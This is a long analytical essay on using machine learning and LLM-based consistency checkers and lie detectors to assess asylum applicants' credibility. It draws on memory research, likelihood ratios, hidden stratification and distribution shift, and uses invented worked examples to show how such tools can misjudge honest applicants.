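Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes how website owners, long before LLMs, hid keywords from human readers in white text to rise in search rankings. People can also adapt honestly to a known criterion. If applicants learn that an asylum office scores accounts for detail, a lawyer may advise a client who worked as a printer to describe the press, the paper and the cell. The client might also use an LLM to turn his notes into a fluent statement. Every word could be true, but someone with an invented story can get the same help.

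Suppose that 80% of true accounts and 40% of invented ones are detailed. Detail then doubles the odds that an account is true. If coaching raises these figures to 95% and 90%, detail barely changes the odds. A lack of detail still halves them, whereas before coaching it cut them to a third. An official who kept relying on detail would continue to count its absence against honest people who were not coached.

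Researchers call the general problem strategic classification. Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised it in 2016 as a game in which the office first chooses a rule *f*, equal to 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. An applicant whose real features are *x* then presents the features *x′* that maximise

b·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where *b* is the value of acceptance to the applicant and *c* is the cost of the change. The office wants a rule that will still be accurate after applicants respond to it.

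For example, suppose an office accepts accounts that score at least 6 out of 10 for detail. If acceptance is worth 3.5 units to an applicant and each extra point takes one unit to gain, everyone who would naturally score 3 or more will reach 6. The office can restore the original group by raising its threshold to 9, which only people with a natural score of 6 or more will reach. But if the printer naturally scores 7 and has no lawyer, he might need two units for each extra point. Reaching 9 would then take four units, more than acceptance is worth to him, so he would stay at 7 and the office would refuse him.

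In a real asylum case, acceptance can be worth almost any effort, so the difficulty of faking a cue deters few people who can find help. A cue stays reliable longer if dishonest applicants cannot produce it at all, as with the digital signature on a passport chip. An office could try to keep its other criteria secret, but lawyers who see many decisions can infer some of them, and an applicant who wants to appeal needs to know why the office refused him.

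## Inconsistent testimony and automated consistency checks

A program that compares the printer's registration form with his interview transcript will find two contradictions, even though nobody altered either document. They give different dates for his arrest (April and 14 March) and different lengths for his detention (one week and nine days). Officials make similar comparisons. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility decisions, cites Granhag and colleagues (2005), who found that the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions.

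### Comparing two statements by machine

A developer could build a consistency checker that works in four steps:

1. An LLM extracts claims from each document and records who did what, when and for how long. The form yields an arrest in April, a detention of one week and the union as the reason. The transcript yields many more claims, including the beating and the uncle's payment.
2. A second program aligns the claims, pairing those that seem to describe the same event.
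3. A classifier labels each pair as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated, with a probability for each label. Researchers call this task natural language inference.
4. The checker adds up the contradiction probabilities and divides by the number of pairs, so that a long interview does not score worse merely because it is long.

Suppose the classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.95 to the two arrest dates, 0.60 to the two lengths of detention and 0.05 to the two mentions of the union. The average is 0.53, so at a threshold of 0.5 the checker flags the file. If the developer had set it to treat durations within three days of each other as equal, the second probability might be 0.10 and the average 0.37, and the checker would not flag the file.

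The checker can also align statements about different events. If the police had held him again for a night in April, it might pair that arrest with the one in March and report a contradiction between two true statements. Widely used training sets for natural language inference consist of short sentence pairs, many of them about a single photographed scene. Models trained on them tend to treat any two similar sentences as descriptions of one event.

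The form doesn't mention the beating, so the checker has nothing to compare it with. A developer has to decide whether the checker should ignore such a claim or count it as a late addition. Counting it as a late addition penalises everyone whose form had only one line for reasons.

### Contradictions the applicant never uttered

The checker compares a clerk's note with a transcript of an interpreter's words, made by a typist or a speech-recognition program, so it does not receive what the printer said.

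Suppose his country uses a calendar like Ethiopia's, in which the seventh month runs from 10 March to 8 April. He named that month to the clerk, who looked it up and wrote "April". At the interview he gave the day as well, and the interpreter converted the date to 14 March. His answers were consistent, but nobody can tell that from the form.

The interpreter's correction can cause another error. If she said "April, sorry, March" and the extraction program does not record who was speaking, it will list both months as the printer's own statements, and the transcript will seem to contradict itself as well as the form.

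Kinship words often have no exact translation. Some languages use the same word for a father's brother and other older men in the family. If a different interpreter translated that word as "an older cousin" at an appeal hearing, the checker would flag a change in the printer's account of who paid for his release.

Transcription adds its own mistakes. Speech recognition can turn "nine days" into "five days", and a typist can leave out the word "about". Töredi, Skrifvars and colleagues (2026) describe a planned check for such errors in *Using a Cross-Cultural Incentivized Lie Paradigm to Investigate Decision-making*, a set of slides on an experiment with asylum interviews. A program will transcribe the recordings, and people who know both Finnish and Turkish will compare the transcripts with the audio. An office that keeps only the transcript cannot make this comparison later.

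The question may also have been different the second time. The clerk asked why the printer had left, and "one week" is a natural length to give in a short answer, but the official asked him to count the days. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) point out in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* that the exact wording of a question can change the details in the answer. The transcript does not always show the wording that the applicant heard. In *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims*, Selim, Korkman and colleagues (2022) cite research that found interpreters alter officials' statements as well as applicants'.

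In 236 German first-instance asylum judgments from January to March 2017, judges cited internal inconsistency against the applicant 51 times. They accepted only 7 times that something else, such as stress or an interpreter's mistake, might explain a weakness in the account, and rejected such explanations 18 times. The explanation they rejected most often was an interpreter's mistake.

One of the successful applicants had not mentioned at his first interview that he had been active in a Kurdish regional parliament. The court accepted that he had struggled to communicate with the interpreter, who had also told him to be brief. In another case, the court noted a complaint that the interpreter did not speak the applicant's language properly, then ignored it.

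These figures do not show how many contradictions interpreters caused, because German courts publish only a small and unrepresentative selection of their judgments. The interpreter is also usually the only person in the room who speaks both languages, so a mistake can go unnoticed.

### How honest accounts change

Even a perfect record would contain discrepancies, because honest people seldom tell a story the same way twice. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested this with refugees whom Britain had admitted in groups under a United Nations programme. These refugees had no obvious reason to invent anything, since none of them had told their story to gain asylum.

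Of the 43 people who began the study, 27 Kosovans and 12 Bosnians completed two interviews, three to 32 weeks apart. They described one traumatic event and one other event, and answered the same 15 questions about each at both interviews. They also rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience.

Herlihy and colleagues counted the details that differed at the second interview, including new information, and divided that count by the number of details in the first. The average rate was 0.32, individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65, and nobody gave two identical accounts. One man first said of the military police that "we were slapped around" and later that "we were badly beaten". Some participants had lived through several similar events and may have mixed them up.

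Peripheral details changed more often than central ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in every test. Delay seemed to matter only for people with severe trauma symptoms, among whom longer delays went with more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70).

Herlihy and colleagues consider the effect of delay probably their most important finding for asylum policy, since it suggests that a slow procedure makes traumatised people look less credible. But they had not predicted this effect, and it is hard to separate from other differences between the Bosnians and the Kosovans. The Bosnians waited 159 days on average, compared with 29 for the Kosovans, and were also older.

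The printer waited eight months, slightly longer than anyone in the study, and his doctor noted poor memory. If an honest person changed each detail independently with probability 0.32, he would have a 31% chance of repeating all three details on the printer's form (0.68³). With ten details, the chance would be 2%. These estimates are rough because the 0.32 includes new information and some people change far more than others. Still, the more details a checker compares, the more likely it is to find a contradiction in an honest account.

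A much smaller study had a different result. For *Consistency of Autobiographical Memories in Asylum Seekers* (2008), Eytan, Laurencon and colleagues interviewed seven West African asylum seekers in Switzerland twice, six weeks apart. About 82% of answers about traumatic events and 83% of those about happy events were identical, and the researchers concluded that discrepancies were not common. Still, more than one answer in six changed. The researchers suggest that applicants in Switzerland become more coherent because they have to tell their story several times, so consistency may partly reflect practice.

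Recent evidence shows that trauma reports also change substantially outside the asylum system. El-Jamal, Al Barathie and Karam (2026), in *Inconsistency in trauma reporting*, surveyed staff at a Beirut hospital roughly six months after the 2020 port explosion and again at least two years after it. Both surveys asked about traumas before the explosion, so the correct answers could not have changed. Of 280 people, 102 reported more kinds of trauma the second time and 100 reported fewer. Those who had developed probable depression were more likely to report more the second time.

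The two surveys used checklists rather than narratives. Comparing the total number of traumas each person reported misses some changes, because someone who dropped one trauma and added another would appear consistent. About 66% of people changed their answer about exposure to war. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would change only half the time, so a difference between the surveys may have contributed, along with memory.

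Dates seem especially likely to vary between accounts. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, a review of clinicians' reports, describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo whose affidavit spread several traumatic episodes over a number of years. When she spoke to a clinician, she placed them all within a few months. An automated checker could flag every date in her account even if every episode had happened.

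A consistent account is not necessarily accurate. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, a paper on eyewitness memory, cites research in which consistency and accuracy were not strongly related. A witness can repeat the same mistake in both interviews, or contradict the first interview by correcting a mistake in the second.

### How far a contradiction should change a belief

Anyone who infers from a contradiction that an account is false makes several assumptions. They assume that the two statements really conflict, that the conflict comes from the applicant and not from a clerk, an interpreter or a program, and that liars contradict themselves noticeably more often than honest people. They also assume that the false part matters to the claim, but a person may lie about his route to protect someone who helped him and still tell the truth about his arrest.

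A likelihood ratio measures how well a contradiction separates false accounts from true ones. It is the proportion of false accounts that contain a contradiction divided by the proportion of true accounts that contain one. To update a belief, multiply the odds that the account is false by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 70% of false accounts and 55% of true accounts contain a discrepancy. A discrepancy is then 1.27 times as likely in a false account as in a true one (0.70 / 0.55). If an official thought the printer's account was as likely to be false as true, finding a discrepancy should raise her odds that it is false to 1.27 to 1, a probability of 56%. If she had started at 20%, she should move only to 24%.

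If the probability of falsehood is 56%, the account still has a 44% chance of being true. It would fail on the balance of probabilities but could meet the lower standard of a reasonable degree of likelihood. With the same assumed figures, finding no discrepancy would give a ratio of 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67, and lower the probability of falsehood from 50% to 40%.

The three-feature model from the first section penalizes discrepancies much more heavily. Its weight of 0.8 multiplies the odds of rejection by e^0.8, or 2.2, for each discrepancy, and by about 5 for the printer's two. Both sets of figures are invented, but a weight learned from past decisions reflects how officials treated discrepancies, not the likelihood ratio.

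Counting several contradictions separately can also exaggerate the evidence. Two independent contradictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.27, would raise the probability from 50% to 62%. But a single mistake in converting dates between calendars can change the dates of the arrest, the release and the departure. The checker would then report three contradictions that together are only evidence of one conversion error.

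### Four kinds of consistency

The 70% and 55% are assumptions, but experiments on lying give some idea of the real difference. In *The inconsistent suspect*, Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag distinguish four kinds of consistency: between one person's statements, within a single statement, between the statements of different members of a group, and between a statement and other evidence. The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies of these kinds of consistency, with about 4,370 participants.

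It reports *g*, the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' average inconsistency, in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts *g* into the probability that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, where 50% is chance. This conversion assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Comparison | Example from the printer's file | *g* | Liar less consistent |
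|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements by one person | Form and interview | 0.05 | 51% |
| Parts of one statement | Two pages of the transcript | 0.22 | 56% |
| Statements by several people | His account and his sister's | 0.39 | 61% |
| Statement and other evidence | His account and the doctor's findings | 1.38 | 84% |

The checker compares the form with the interview, which is the least informative of the four comparisons. The analysis supports the view that liars are as consistent as truth-tellers across repeated statements. The small difference between the two within a single statement was not robust and came mainly from rare outright contradictions. The result for groups was inconclusive.

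Liars tend to prepare a story and repeat it, so their statements are often consistent. Experiments with students and police officers found that inconsistencies and evasive answers revealed lies when the questions made repetition difficult. This supports asking questions applicants have not rehearsed. But honest people's answers also change with the question, so an office would need to know how often its new questions produce contradictions in true accounts.

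The figures may differ in real asylum cases. A study participant has far less to lose than the printer, and more realistic experiments are needed, according to the preprint. But officials cannot safely rely on their own expectations instead. *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations* (2022) found that assumptions about how truthful applicants present their claims only partly agreed with research on memory, trauma and cross-cultural communication.

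### Detecting lies from words

Consistency is only one possible sign of lying, so a developer might hope that a model could combine many weak signs into a reliable judgement. People are not good at judging whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which people made this judgement without special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They tended to believe what they heard, but professionals whose job is to detect deception may be less inclined to believe, or may tend towards disbelief, according to research that Selim and colleagues cite.

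German courts commonly rely on the Undeutsch hypothesis, named after the psychologist Udo Undeutsch. It holds that accounts of real experiences differ in content from invented ones. Criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) applies this idea through a checklist of 19 features supposed to be more common in true accounts, such as unusual details, descriptions of interactions with others and spontaneous corrections.

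In some controlled experiments, assessors who applied criteria of this kind to written transcripts, as software would, were wrong about 30% of the time. Defenders of the method object that the experiments leave out the interview, in which a good official can ask for missing details or clear up an ambiguity.

Töredi and colleagues cite research in which the presence of a CBCA criterion makes it more likely that an account comes from experience, but its absence does not count against the account. An ordinary classifier does not automatically follow this rule. If an unusual detail lowers a transcript's falsehood score, a transcript without one scores higher by comparison. A consistency checker could even treat a spontaneous correction as a contradiction, although CBCA counts it in the account's favor.

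Cultural differences also complicate the use of detail. Töredi and colleagues note that people from individualistic cultures are more likely than those from collectivistic ones to give long accounts of specific events and to focus on themselves. A model trained mainly on one group could treat the other group's usual way of describing events as a sign of fabrication.

The University of Würzburg describes experiments led by Alicia von Schenk and Victor Klockmann in which AI outperformed human judges at detecting lies in text. Such a result applies most directly to statements like those tested. In 2023, Riccardo Loconte and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM on three collections of true and false statements, about opinions, memories and plans. It did well on new statements from the same collections, but when they trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell almost to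 the level of guessing.

One likely reason is that people lie differently about different things. The words that mark a false opinion may be common in true memories. In an asylum transcript, the interpreter also chose most of the words, so a classifier that relies on pronouns or hesitations could be measuring the interpreter's habits instead of the applicant's.

Larger, general-purpose models do not necessarily avoid the problem. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. They varied the length and type of recording, the proportion of liars and the persona they assigned to the model.

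The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, whom it usually classified as truthful. When people answered questions about whether they had cheated, it classified more than three-quarters of them as lying. In another set of interviews, on which human judges score over 70%, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic, because most people were then honest and the model classified almost everyone as lying.

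*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news article on this research, reports that in one experiment the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it called 80.5% of honest people liars. The table shows how much a verdict of "lying" from each source should change an initial 50% belief that someone is lying.

| Judge | Lies judged to be lies | Truths judged to be lies | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the account is false |
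|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Bond and DePaulo's average | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, in one experiment | 85.8% | 80.5% | 1.07 | 52% |
| Criteria-based assessors, if wrong 30% of the time on both lies and truths | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 70% |

The model detected 85.8% of lies, but it also labelled honest people as liars so often that the label is nearly worthless. This is why a vendor should report the results for lies and truths separately. Markowitz and Levine tested only one model, which newer ones have long since overtaken, and they used audio and video instead of written files, so their results cannot show how a 2026 model would classify the printer's transcript.

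Better evidence about asylum interviews may come from an experiment by Töredi and colleagues, which was still collecting data in August 2026. They plan to interview 128 Turkish people through interpreters who work on real Finnish asylum cases. Half will give true accounts of their experiences as members of sexual or gender minorities in Turkey, and half will invent such experiences. Participants receive €20, plus €3 as an incentive to be believed. Unlike asylum offices, which almost never know which accounts are true, the researchers will know, but the reward is tiny compared with protection from persecution.

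### Contradictions that deserve weight

Some contradictions are much stronger evidence than a difference between March and April. The preprint's value of 1.38 applies to conflicts between a statement and other evidence. In the printer's case, the other evidence could be a reliable record that he was in another country from 10 to 25 March, when he says he was in a police cell. If 60% of false accounts and 10% of true ones conflict with evidence of that quality, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a 50% belief that the account is false rises to 86%.

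The evidence has to be sound. If the office's records were wrong often enough that 30% of true accounts conflicted with them, the ratio would fall to 2 and the belief would rise only to 67%. The photographed warrant is a poor standard for testing the printer's account, because nobody has established that the warrant is reliable. A general country report is also weak evidence against him if it merely fails to mention raids on his union.

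In the pooled experiments, liars contradicted the evidence more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually, because a liar who knows the evidence can fit his story to it. EU law requires officials to give applicants a chance to explain apparent contradictions. An official can disclose evidence late and still meet this requirement by asking open questions first, then showing the applicant the evidence and recording his explanation.

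A contradiction between two statements can also deserve weight when it concerns the main event. In one of the German cases, an Afghan man first said that the Taliban had stopped him twice, threatening him the first time and hurting him with a knife the second. In court he described only one incident and eventually no knife attack. Confusion over calendars or kinship terms would not explain the difference, and the court questioned him about it directly.

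The court also considered whether he generally spoke vaguely, but decided that he did not, because he talked vividly about his work at a bank and his trips to the market. This was a sensible check, but it could not rule out that trauma had affected his memory of the attack. *Untested assumptions* cites a study in which asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress disorder and depression tended to recall events without specific details. A medical assessment might have helped the court decide whether trauma explained his vagueness about the attack.

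Whether a contradiction is informative therefore depends on facts that a similarity score does not contain. The official needs to know whether the detail was central for the applicant, whether he heard the same question both times, and whether one mistake could explain several differences. Above all, she needs to know how often honest people in his position contradict themselves in the same way. Honest applicants often give inconsistent dates and durations, but they would rarely forget which country they were in.

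A checker can still save her time by finding passages for her to compare. It should show both passages in full, identify the speaker, and link to the recording and the original question, without combining the differences into a credibility score. She can then ask the printer, through another interpreter, which month he named to the clerk. If that month runs from 10 March to 8 April, the two dates agree. If the contradiction probability for that pair were then set to 0.05, his score would fall from 0.53 to 0.23.

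## Thin files, rare claims and changes after training

A consistency checker needs two statements to compare, and many case files contain only one. Other files contain a kind of claim that rarely appears in the training data, or concern a country that has changed since the developers trained the model. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between the training data and the cases the model is used on.

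### What a blank can mean

The printer's file has no passport. His government may have refused him one, the police may have kept it, or a smuggler may have taken it. He may also have hidden it because a stamp in it would contradict his story, or a clerk may have forgotten to scan it. In the three-feature model from the first section, all of these give *p* = 0.

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the reason for a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when someone hides a passport because of what it contains. More files of the same kind do not help a model distinguish this person from one who fled without papers, because the passport is missing from both their files.

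Software has to replace the blank with something. Suppose 60% of past applicants had a passport. The printer's score then depends on how the developer handles the missing passport.

| Treatment of the blank | Value of *p* | Printer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Treat absence as evidence | 0 | 0.69 |
| Let an LLM supply a likely answer | 1 | 0.48 |

Filling in a missing passport field with the average gives both an honest person and one with something to hide a value of 0.6. This lowers both their scores and removes any sign that a document is missing.

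An LLM that turns the transcript into a data sheet might write that the printer travelled on his passport, because people who cross borders usually do. The mistake happens to help him here, since his score of 0.48 is just below the threshold of 0.5. But an official who reads the data sheet may ask him where the passport is and treat his answer as a contradiction. This kind of error is hard to notice because it leaves no blank in the data.

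A missing document can be evidence, but its strength depends on whether the person could have had one. Suppose 60% of people with false accounts and 30% of people with true ones arrive without a passport. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a missing passport doubles the odds that an account is false. Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, can rarely get a passport. If 95% of them lack one whether or not their accounts are true, the ratio for them is 1 and a missing passport is not evidence either way. A model that gives a missing passport the same weight for everyone would still double the odds that their accounts are false.

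The Danish appeal data show how easily different situations can be recorded as the same value. Katsikouli and colleagues used a program to search the summaries for phrases about membership of a party or an armed group. The program recorded only whether it found any, so an applicant who belonged to no party got the same value as one whose summary did not mention the subject. For about one applicant in five, it found no ethnicity. The board had also refused every applicant who did not disclose a country of origin. A model trained on these cases could learn to associate an unknown country with refusal, and then predict refusal for a stateless person whose origin the clerk did not know how to record.

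Missing information can also improve a score. If the office had never interviewed the printer, there would be no transcript to contradict his form. The discrepancy count *d* would be 0, and his score would fall from 0.69 to 0.31, the same score the model would give a man whose interview matched his form.

A developer can reduce these errors by recording why something is missing, with separate codes for "the applicant explained that he has none", "nobody asked" and "the software found nothing". But old files often don't include the reason, and dividing the blanks by reason leaves fewer examples of each. Selim and colleagues note that few asylum seekers can support their claims with documents or witnesses, so an office cannot set aside files with blanks as exceptions.

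### Rare claims and average error

A second invented applicant is a hairdresser from the printer's country. The office refused her first claim, which was about a family dispute. A year later she applied again on the grounds that her country imprisons people who leave its main religion. She had joined a church in the host country, though she knows little of its doctrine.

Officials often doubt conversions that follow an asylum refusal. But Selim and colleagues cite research in which religious conversion tended to follow a crisis, and a study of 124 refugees in Europe who had moved from Islam to Christianity. Some had converted suddenly, while others had grown fond of church members and joined in their activities before they came to believe. A sincere convert may therefore know little about her new religion, and an insincere one can memorise the answers to a knowledge test. None of the refugees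 reported converting to gain asylum, but this is weak evidence because they had volunteered for the interviews and had little reason to admit it.

So lateness and lack of detail may mean something different in the hairdresser's file than in most others. An ordinary training procedure has little reason to take this into account, because it looks for the lowest average error. If group *g* supplies n_g of the *n* training files and has an average error of E_g, training minimises

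(n₁/n)E₁ + (n₂/n)E₂ + …

Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 files contain common kinds of claim and the other 100 contain conversions. One possible rule counts a late claim against the applicant, and another ignores lateness.

| Rule | Errors on common claims | Errors on conversions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts lateness | 990 | 50 | 1,040 |
| Ignores lateness | 1,089 | 15 | 1,104 |

Training would choose the first rule because it makes 64 fewer errors overall, even though it is wrong about half the converts.

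A more flexible model could give lateness a smaller weight for converts, but it would have to learn that weight from 100 files, including any that officials had decided wrongly. Selim and colleagues review one study of 110 claims from people who feared violence connected with witchcraft, and another of only eight claims from people with no religion. In the second, officials refused a humanist for knowing too little about Greek philosophers. If those eight files were the only ones from non-believers in the training data, that one decision would strongly affect what the model learned about them.

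### Shortcuts and hidden stratification

When a model has few examples of a kind of claim, it may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but doesn't make a claim true or well-founded. Nationality is a likely shortcut. Suppose the office has decided 1,000 claims from the hairdresser's country, accepting 24 of the 40 converts and 48 of the 960 other applicants. A model that refused everyone from that country would match 92.8% of the decisions, but it would refuse all 24 converts whom the office accepted.

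In the Danish study, religion, type of claim and date of entry most influenced the random forest's predictions, followed by ethnicity and nationality. But the religion data may be less useful for assessing converts, because Katsikouli and colleagues merged most rare religions into a category called "Others" and dropped some that appeared only once. Recording one religion per applicant also leaves out the change of religion, which is the basis of a convert's claim.

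An average of 92.8% does not show the results for the converts. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when data contain unrecognised subgroups, and a good overall result can conceal poor performance on some of them.

A clear example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

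A medical letter could have a similar effect in asylum files. Applicants with good lawyers are probably more likely to get one, so a model might learn to associate letters with success and do badly on torture victims who have no lawyer. The comparison is imperfect because the letter about the printer's scars is also evidence for his account, whereas a chest drain only results from an earlier diagnosis.

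Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subgroups. First, experts can list subgroups in advance and label the test cases. This labelling showed that a model detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Second, a reviewer can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how they discovered the problem with chest drains. Third, a clustering program can group similar cases so that an analyst can compare error rates. Among the chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, drains appeared in 17% of those in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster. Clustering did not separate the known subgroups well on X-rays of bones and joints.

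Checking results by nationality, age and sex is easier because most offices already record them. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such checks cannot detect failures linked to something nobody recorded. In asylum files, that could be whether the interpreter knew the applicant's dialect or the vocabulary of her church. Errors are also harder to review than in medicine. A radiologist can see a collapsed lung by looking at the X-ray again, but rereading the hairdresser's file won't show a reviewer whether her conversion is sincere.

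### Three kinds of shift

A model can also become less accurate because something changed after training. Let *x* be the contents of a file and *y* the correct answer, such as whether the claim is well-founded. The probability of seeing a particular combination of the two can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the file's contents. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift according to which part of the distribution changes between training (P₀) and use (P₁).

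In covariate shift, different files arrive but the same contents still imply the same answer:

P₁(x) ≠ P₀(x), P₁(y | x) = P₀(y | x)

A new flight route may bring applicants from a country the office has rarely dealt with. If conditions there have not changed, the correct judgement on any given file stays the same, but the model may still do badly because it had few such files to learn from. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the assumption behind this kind of case as one in which the observed features fully explain the shift. That is often doubtful in asylum work, because a new route may also attract people who differ in ways the file does not record.

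In label shift, the share of each answer changes, but files with the same answer look the same as before:

P₁(y) ≠ P₀(y), P₁(x | y) = P₀(x | y)

This could happen if a rumour that the host country accepts everyone attracted more people with weak claims. If the share of well-founded claims changes from π₀ to π₁, an analyst can correct the model's probabilities with

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

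For example, suppose half the training claims were well-founded and the model gives a file a 40% chance of being well-founded. If only 20% of claims are now well-founded, the file's chance falls to 14%.

An office knows how many claims it accepts, but not these shares. Selim and colleagues cite a Finnish sample of 243 applications by Iraqis, in which the acceptance rate fell from 62% in 2015 to 19% in 2017. Weaker claims, a safer Iraq or stricter officials could each explain the drop. A developer who adjusted the model to the new rate would be assuming that claims had become weaker.

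In concept shift, the same contents imply a different answer:

P₁(y | x) ≠ P₀(y | x)

Before the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, an Afghan who said that Taliban fighters were running a checkpoint outside a ministry in the city centre would have sounded unbelievable. A month later, the same statement would have been unremarkable. Adding the date to the features of a model trained before the takeover would not solve this, because none of its training files would have a later date.

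The fall of Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024 changed the risks that Syrian asylum seekers faced if they returned. Until then, desertion from the Syrian army was a strong reason to fear return. Afterwards, deserters no longer had to fear Assad's military courts, while his former officers might have had new reasons to be afraid. Germany and several other European countries paused decisions on Syrian claims within days. A classifier trained before then will keep scoring claims unless someone switches it off, and its confidence scores may be as high as before.

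Such a change can look like a change in credibility in an outcome predictor's scores. If the printer's government fell, officials might refuse many more dockworkers while believing them as often as before. A model trained on the new decisions would give dockworkers higher refusal scores, and anyone who read those scores as credibility ratings would conclude that dockworkers had started to lie.

### Measured losses on later cases

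The best recent measurements come from courts and do not concern asylum or credibility. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained four language models to predict from the facts of Ukrainian civil and commercial cases whether a court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. The data cover a pre-war period (2008–2013), the years after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and the full-scale invasion (2022–2026).

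He reports macro-F1, which is F1 computed separately for each of the three outcomes and then averaged. Models trained on pre-war rulings scored between 11.2 and 27.2 percentage points lower on rulings from the invasion period than on pre-war ones. That gap reflects both outdated training and the greater difficulty of the later cases. The last two columns of the table give a fairer comparison, with the same kind of model trained on rulings from the invasion period.

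| Model | Pre-war training, pre-war cases | Pre-war training, invasion cases | Invasion training, invasion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 |

By this fairer measure, outdated training lowered scores by 13.4 to 18.4 points. The two models first trained on large amounts of legal text lost 18.4 and 14.2 points, much like the other two. Ovcharov concludes that the legal-text models hold up better over time because their scores fell by only 11 or 12 points, but they scored poorly even on pre-war cases.

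The preprint also gives a second, lower figure (64.4) for XLM-R Base on pre-war cases, so the exact losses are uncertain. The general result is more secure, because *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), Ovcharov's companion study, found a similar drop of 27.9 points with a simpler classifier based on word frequencies. Outcomes were nearly balanced in each period's data, so a change in the share of successful claims probably explains little of the loss. War is an extreme test, however, and the effect might be much smaller in a country with stable courts.

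In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) studied a less dramatic change. They trained models on judgments up to July 2019 to predict how much compensation the European Court of Human Rights awards for suffering, then tested them on judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. Awards of zero rose from 25.1% of cases in the earlier period to 32.9% in the later one. The researchers divided the later cases into 1,000 that resembled the earlier ones and 1,897 that were less similar.

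The most accurate model was wrong by €8,143 on average for familiar cases and €10,797 for unfamiliar ones. Part of this increase came from the cases themselves, because the error from guessing the same typical amount every time also rose, from €9,752 to €11,668. Compared with that guess, the model reduced the error by 16.5% on familiar cases but only 7.5% on unfamiliar ones.

Some published accuracy figures don't measure this kind of loss. Katsikouli and colleagues divided the Danish cases at random, so the training and test sets could both include decisions from 2013. That year the board reversed an unusually high share of refusals, which the researchers think probably reflects a new interpretation of the law for certain kinds of case. A model trained only on earlier years would have had no examples of that change. The researchers also cite a model of European Court of Human Rights decisions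 whose accuracy dropped from 75% to 58% when its developers delayed updating it.

### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some training cases count more than others. For covariate shift, each old file gets the weight

w(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x)

so that the weighted files have the same mix as the new ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old files concern conversions, but 20% of new ones do. Each old conversion file then gets a weight of 20 and every other file about 0.81. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a rough measure of how much information the weighted files contain. Here it falls from 1,000 to about 215. If an official wrongly refused one of the ten converts, that mistake now counts 20 times. And if there were no conversion files at all, there would be nothing to reweight.

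To help with rare groups, a developer can give every group equal total weight or train the model to minimise the error of whichever group does worst. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume that someone knows the groups or can approximate them. They therefore help little with hidden subgroups.

*CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and co-authors, 2025) compared several approaches on Swiss data about people with protected status. The models predicted whether each person would find work within two years in one of 26 cantons, some of which had received few people. The table shows the results for random forests. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

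| Approach | Error, all cantons | Error, smallest third of cantons |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| A separate model for each canton | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| Equal total weight for each canton | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Extra weight on cases an earlier model got wrong | 0.138 | 0.144 |

Separate models did worse in small cantons because there was too little data, and equal weighting did not help there. Another approach, which does not require known groups, made predictions much worse. A general model with a correction for each canton did better, with an overall error of 0.092. The researchers' own method also lets similar cantons share a correction.

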